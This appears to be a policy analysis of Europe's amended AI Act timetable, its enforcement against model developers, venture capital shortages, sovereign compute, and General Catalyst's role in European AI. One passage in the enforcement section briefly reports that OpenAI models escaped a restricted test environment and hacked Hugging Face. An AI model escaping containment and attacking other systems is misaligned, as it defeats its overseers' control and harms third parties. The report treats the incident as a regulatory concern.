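| Duties | Original start | Start with the two-year pause | Start under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | August 2028 | December 2027 |
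| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | No separate date requested | August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The July signatories got a 16-month delay for listed uses, rather than the 24 months they wanted, and no pause for general-purpose models. The official reasons for the delay match the signatories' argument about standards, but the legislators do not mention the letter.

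Some companies may gain more than the delay, because the amended Act also clarifies an exemption for products already on sale. A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, but a company that often redesigns its software would lose the exemption sooner.

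The signatories also got part of the simplification they wanted:

- All small and medium-sized companies, and no longer only the very smallest, may use a simpler system of quality management for high-risk products.
- An AI component that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, so fewer products fall into the high-risk category.
- Machinery makers will follow AI requirements written into machinery law instead of complying directly with two sets of rules.
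- Where other product laws already give equal protection, the Commission can switch off the matching duties in the AI Act.

These changes address real duplication and formally keep the level of protection. They do not remove the high-risk duties, and the EU added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps comes into force* (2026) reported.

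According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026. In November the Commission was consulting, until January 2027, on a template that some users of high-risk systems will need for assessing effects on fundamental rights. If the standards are also late, companies will have the same reason as before to ask for another delay in 2027.

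### Enforcement against model developers

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

In July OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and how the companies had changed their practices. Under the pause that the July 2025 signatories requested, the duties underlying these questions would not have applied until August 2027. The incidents weaken General Catalyst's contrast between real harms and hypothetical risks, since loss of control over a model had seemed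 hypothetical to many people in early 2025.

Despite these duties, the EU's response has not been strong. The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Hugging Face attack was also legally awkward because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, complained that enforcement was too weak. In November, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to use the Act's full powers, including fines and removal from the market, and argued that this would benefit European companies.

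## Capital markets and sovereign compute, late 2025 to December 2026

After July 2025, zu Fürstenberg stopped taking part in the public dispute over the AI Act. Her statements since then concern confidence, money for growing companies and Europe's dependence on American technology. Most of these themes appear in a book she published in January 2025.

Zu Fürstenberg and Kloepfer (2025), in *Wie gut wir sind, zeigt sich in Krisenzeiten* ("How good we are shows in times of crisis"), object to calling Germany the sick man of Europe. They argue that Europe has produced few large technology companies partly because its start-ups and established industry had too little to do with each other. German machine builders understand complicated production, and AI founders know how to make it more efficient. Zu Fürstenberg wants venture capitalists to bring the two together and steer some of industry's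 profits into new companies. She also hopes to win back Europeans who have worked at big American technology firms.

In an interview her publisher, Piper, released with the book, she said that Europe needed more capital but that a change of mindset mattered more. She quoted one of her founders, who thought Europe had the talent and lacked only courage and backbone. A few months earlier, in the podcast with Lewin, she had talked mostly about money. The book explains her merger with General Catalyst as a way to get capital that Europe, and especially Germany, urgently needs. Courage may help founders start a company, but they still need capital for later funding rounds. The date by which she hoped to see three European companies among the world's ten largest in technology also moved from about 2034 to 2040.

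Corinna Budras interviewed zu Fürstenberg for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) in February 2025, under a headline that translates as "Progress isn't enough. We must win!" Zu Fürstenberg told Europeans not to let Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for AI data centres, intimidate them. She blamed fragmented markets for Europe's failure in the first wave of internet companies and thought AI offered a new chance. That August, Dechant and zu Fürstenberg (2025) wrote in *Is the European founders' renaissance real?* that Europe was finally having its moment but would need discipline to make it last. By June 2026 her theme was independence, and she spoke at an event the BDI listed as "Sovereignty made by Europe".

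### Why growing companies run short of money

General Catalyst wrote in its February 2025 report that early-stage investment in Europe had reached levels similar to those in the United States, but gave no figures. The claim is compatible with Draghi's finding that the EU attracts only 5% of the world's venture capital, because early rounds are small and a few very large late rounds dominate the total.

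Late rounds are hard to fill because many venture funds are too small. A €300 million fund that puts no more than a tenth of its money into any one company can invest €30 million, so it would take 15 such funds to fill a round like the €450 million one that General Catalyst led for Helsing. Larger funds need backers who can lock up hundreds of millions for about a decade. Pension funds are well suited to this because they owe most of their money far in the future. But in Germany and several other EU countries, most pension contributions go straight to today's pensioners, leaving much less to invest. Pension funds supplied only 7% of EU venture funding between 2013 and 2023.

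The United States was once in a similar position. Olson, a columnist, describes how American pension managers long had to judge every investment by whether a prudent person would make it, which ruled out most start-ups. In 1979 the Department of Labor clarified that managers should consider the safety of the whole portfolio. Over the next eight years pension funds' share of the money in American venture firms rose from 15% to more than 50%. Congress also cut capital gains tax in those years, so the rule change probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The change also relied on large pension funds that already existed, which much of Europe would have to build first.

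Europe has plenty of savings. According to Fortune's *Can Europe’s financial markets fuel an industrial revival?* (2025), European households save $1.4 trillion a year, compared with $800 billion for American households. European investors also held $31 billion they had raised but not yet invested. But SAP's Deepa Gautam-Nigge said in June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that large pension funds would rather buy property than back innovative companies.

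National borders make things worse, since many funds raise and invest their money within one country. This may be one reason Europe has few very large investors. Tech Policy Press' *Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Europe’s Missing Venture Capitalist* reports that the ten largest investors account for 73% of the value of venture deals in the United States and 38% in Europe. The article treats this concentration as an American strength, because a large investor can keep funding a company as it grows and can introduce it to customers. The concentration could also be partly a result of success, as the firms that backed Google or Facebook found it easy to raise their next fund.

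A company that can't raise a late round in Europe can take American money or sell itself early. The usual cautionary example is DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The European venture capital firm Atomico (2026) cites analysts who valued DeepMind and the AI chip business of Google's parent, Alphabet, together at more than $700 billion, over 100 times DeepMind's sale price. This comparison exaggerates Europe's loss, because the chip business was never DeepMind's and an independent DeepMind would have lacked Google's computers and money. Still, most of DeepMind's gain in value after the sale went to Alphabet's shareholders.

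Some investors share zu Fürstenberg's view that mindset comes first. On the VivaTech panel, Sebastian Borek of HTGF, a German early-stage fund, said he would choose mindset over money "because the right people always get money". His claim is hard to test because panels seldom include founders who failed to raise money. Another speaker, Jan Henrik Leisse of the quantum computing company eleQtron, was "sick of talking about money" and complained that founders spent more effort on raising it than on their technology. Even ambitious founders seem to lose a lot of time to the shortage of capital.

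### Capital markets union and the public funds

General Catalyst's report ties AI investment to three financial reforms: the capital markets union, solvency rules and securitisation. Solvency rules set how much capital an insurer must hold against risky assets, so lower requirements for shares in young companies would make it cheaper for insurers to back venture funds. Securitisation lets a bank bundle its loans and sell them to investors, so it can lend more. Securitisation would do less for AI start-ups, which seldom have the steady income or collateral that banks want. General Catalyst also asks for "risk-absorbing measures" to encourage banks and investors, which presumably means that the public would bear part of the losses, but it doesn't specify how large a part.

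These proposals follow Draghi, and governments have accepted at least his diagnosis. In January 2026 the French and German finance ministries published a report on financing innovative companies. According to Atomico, they identified a lack of capital as the problem and called it crucial to invest more pension money in technology.

Reform has been slower. The capital markets union, now officially the Savings and Investments Union, was still unfinished in July 2026, when European Investment Bank president Nadia Calviño called for faster progress in an interview with Hanke Vela (2026), *Die Frau, die Europas Kapitalmarkt vorantreibt*. A moderator at VivaTech noted in June 2026 that the single company form Draghi proposed, often called EU Inc, was also still under discussion. It would let a start-up register once and operate under the same company law throughout the EU, and an investor in Paris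 could buy shares in a Polish company without first studying Polish law.

Meanwhile governments are putting in money directly. *Public Money, Private Capital*, from 0100 Conferences, lists a new €15 billion programme at the European Investment Fund, the European Commission's €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund and a German initiative to attract €12 billion from institutions. The €15 billion programme is a fund of funds, which invests in venture funds that choose the companies. It aims to unlock up to €80 billion for scale-ups, so other investors would have to supply as much as €65 billion. Public money can make a fund look safer to cautious pension managers, but the programme still depends on the large private investors that Europe lacks.

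Draghi went further by proposing joint borrowing, which General Catalyst's policy chapter doesn't ask for. Zu Fürstenberg herself has made no known public statement about it. A start-up looking for its next funding round would benefit less from joint borrowing than from a pension fund willing to invest. Joint borrowing is more useful for power lines and public computing centres, which serve many companies and may earn too little to attract private money.

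### What became of the €150 billion?

Investors pledged €150 billion at the launch of the EU AI Champions Initiative, or €30 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. That is large for AI alone but only about 4% of the extra annual investment Draghi thought the whole European economy needed.

Kerkmann and Bomke (2025) reported the next public figure that November in *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"*. The initiative said it had mobilised around €20 billion for European AI companies and projects. An even pace would have produced €22.5 billion in those nine months, so the initiative was close to schedule if both figures measure the same thing. They may not, because "mobilised" could include money that has only been promised, or investments by companies outside the original group of investors. The figure also doesn't show how much of the money would have gone into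 European AI anyway.

The €20 billion figure was announced at the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty, which France and Germany held in Berlin on 18 November. A photograph that Neuhann published in *KI* shows zu Fürstenberg with Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron at the initiative's meeting with investors. The companies' new projects were supposed to add about €1 billion in total. Nextcloud, a German maker of office software, announced that day that it would invest €250 million over five years. It was already spending tens of millions of euros a year on research and development, so the planned €50 million a year may be only partly new.

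Several other announcements were partnerships with no published price. Helsing and Mistral agreed to develop more military AI together, and the insurer Allianz chose Parloa's software to answer customers. Zu Fürstenberg sits on the boards or advisory boards of all three start-ups. According to Kerkmann and Bomke, she said at the summit that industry buys from Europe's AI start-ups because of their quality, not their origin. They also reported that SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would offer Microsoft services to German public bodies from its own data centres, out of reach of American authorities. This protects the data but leaves the German state dependent on Microsoft for the software.

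### Power, chips and American clouds

General Catalyst's report lists several obstacles to sovereign compute. Data centres need a power grid connection, and complicated permits and local resistance keep even large companies from building. European developers have too little access to GPUs, the main type of AI chip. Telecoms companies have strong networks but no working sovereign cloud, so they rely on American providers for critical infrastructure.

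The economist Monika Schnitzer noted in FAZ (2026) that Europe has 5% of the world's computing capacity but produces 20% of its economic output. She argued that more capacity would help Europe keep up and make it more independent, particularly in sensitive and security-related uses. Europe's share of computing capacity doesn't need to match its share of output, because companies can rent computing power from abroad, but the reliability of that supply depends on the country providing it.

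Permits are a regulatory problem, and a more concrete one than most complaints about the AI Act. A company with money and customers still can't run a data centre without electricity. Neither the July 2025 letter nor the digital omnibus would have connected any data centres to the grid. In 2024 zu Fürstenberg also said that energy companies needed help with permits, so she has made this part of the case against regulation herself.

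The report suggests common designs for data centres, energy management and networks. If operators in several countries order the same equipment, suppliers can produce more of it at a lower price. The EU would support the work through existing funds, simpler procedures and public-private partnerships. Draghi also wanted public money for computing, but he hoped to reach scale through mergers of European cloud providers. Shared designs would preserve more competition than mergers, but they would not by themselves create a company able to challenge Amazon or Microsoft. The report gives no budget for these measures.

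The report's most specific idea is that governments should become anchor customers, or large early buyers, by committing dedicated budgets to emerging AI companies in fields such as defence, health care and energy. The orders would bring in revenue and show private buyers that the products work, so growth investors would see the companies as less risky. This would address the shortage of customers, which Bruegel considered the deeper problem, as well as the shortage of capital.

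The Exploration Company, which builds a reusable space capsule, shows that the idea can work. Its founder, Hélène Huby, said at VivaTech that she had started with private money, then persuaded governments to become anchor customers, and that the company had won contracts worth about €2 billion. She warned that a company that waits for public money ends up with an inefficient structure because each government wants part of the technology built at home. General Catalyst expects orders to attract growth capital, but in Huby's experience a company also needs private capital before the orders come, or it loses control over where it builds.

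A budget reserved for "emerging AI leaders" also risks favouritism, because officials would have to decide which companies qualify. Mistral and Helsing would be obvious candidates. If European start-ups are among the best in the world, as zu Fürstenberg says, faster procurement open to everyone might be enough.

### Does high spending give a lasting lead?

No plausible reform of Europe's capital markets would let it match American spending on AI, but General Catalyst argues that it doesn't have to. The report says the advantage from large early investment "has proven ephemeral so far". Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent a fraction as much to reach performance that used to require massive training budgets. The price of running a model had fallen more than a hundredfold in two years. Openly released models let a company run good AI on its own machines without paying to develop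 it.

These savings reduce the cost of reaching a level that someone else has already reached, but the leaders can use them to build something better. The leaders also had far more money to do so in 2026. Borek put Anthropic's latest funding round at around $65 billion, about as much as all European start-ups together raise from venture capital in a year. DeepSeek shows that a rival with less money can come close. Cheaper methods are available to everyone, but so far China has used them better than Europe. In the Bundesbank's *Interview with Fritzi Köhler-Geib*, Köhler-Geib, a member of the German central bank's executive board, placed Europe behind both the United States and China in large AI models.

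According to the report, newer models "think longer" before they answer, which could shift costs from building models to running them. A start-up that rents its computers would then pay a monthly bill instead of making a large investment. But someone must still buy the chips, and in Europe that is usually an American cloud company. Europe's shortage of data centres would matter more if running costs became more important.

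General Catalyst's claim is more convincing for zu Fürstenberg's preferred strategy of adapting AI to European industry. A model that checks welds in a car factory needn't be the most capable in the world, and the factory's own data may matter more than another billion dollars of training. Europe needs engineers and reliable access to good models for this strategy.

Reliable access to AI models became a political question in June 2026, when the United States suspended access to Anthropic's latest models. Davies (2026) reports in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* that the two governments made this call in response. More European data centres alone would not have helped, because users lost access to the model itself. The American decision would not have affected a European model, or an open model that a company had already downloaded, as long as there were computers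 in Europe to run it. The episode is therefore a better argument for Mistral, and for the report's support of open models, than for computing capacity alone.

### An American investor and European sovereignty

Zu Fürstenberg campaigns for European independence while working for an American firm, General Catalyst. The firm manages $43 billion, according to Bits & Pretzels, and has invested $1.8 billion in European technology, about 4% of that total. General Catalyst also owns part of Anthropic, one of the companies Europe fears depending on. The companies in her initiative say they no longer want value to flow to American and Chinese technology firms, but part of any profit investors make on Mistral or Helsing will go to General Catalyst and its backers.

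Zu Fürstenberg is a co-author of the SPARTA papers, which call for European military technology that doesn't depend on the United States. Harici's *Germany’s SPARTA 2.0 plan outlines path to European military independence from US* raises the concern that the state, think tanks and the arms industry now overlap closely, and gives the SPARTA group, which includes the Airbus chairman René Obermann and the economist Moritz Schularick, as an example. An early version of the plan, *Advanced Technology as Europe’s Strategic Imperative* (Enders, zu Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2025), urged Germany to lead investment in autonomous systems, AI and space. Helsing sells autonomous systems, so General Catalyst would profit if governments took the advice. The firm discloses this interest in *From Orbit to Factory Floor*, which calls strategic autonomy an existential test for Europe and says of the technologies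 involved, "we invest across this stack".

Zu Fürstenberg is not known to have replied directly to this objection in public. The closest she has come is the passage in her book that explains the merger as access to capital Europe lacks. In Bloomberg Law's *General Catalyst’s Princess President Wants Europe to Embrace AI* (2026), she described herself as an outsider even in Silicon Valley, but that doesn't settle whose interests she serves. In its February 2025 report, her firm calls for Europe to depend less on foreign technology and, in the same sentence, to encourage foreign direct investment.

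The two wishes are partly compatible. A minority shareholder, as General Catalyst is at Helsing, doesn't normally decide where a company keeps its engineers or whom it supplies. Without American money, some of these companies might have stayed small or moved abroad, which would have done less for European independence. A larger European capital market would make her companies easier to sell, but it would also create competitors for General Catalyst, so her support for one isn't simply self-interest.

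Venture funds usually have to sell their holdings within about ten years, and the highest bidder for a successful European AI company may well be American, as it was for DeepMind. General Catalyst's duty to its backers would then favour selling to that bidder. A stock market listing in Europe would let General Catalyst sell without handing control to a foreign buyer, but that requires European investors with enough money to buy the shares.
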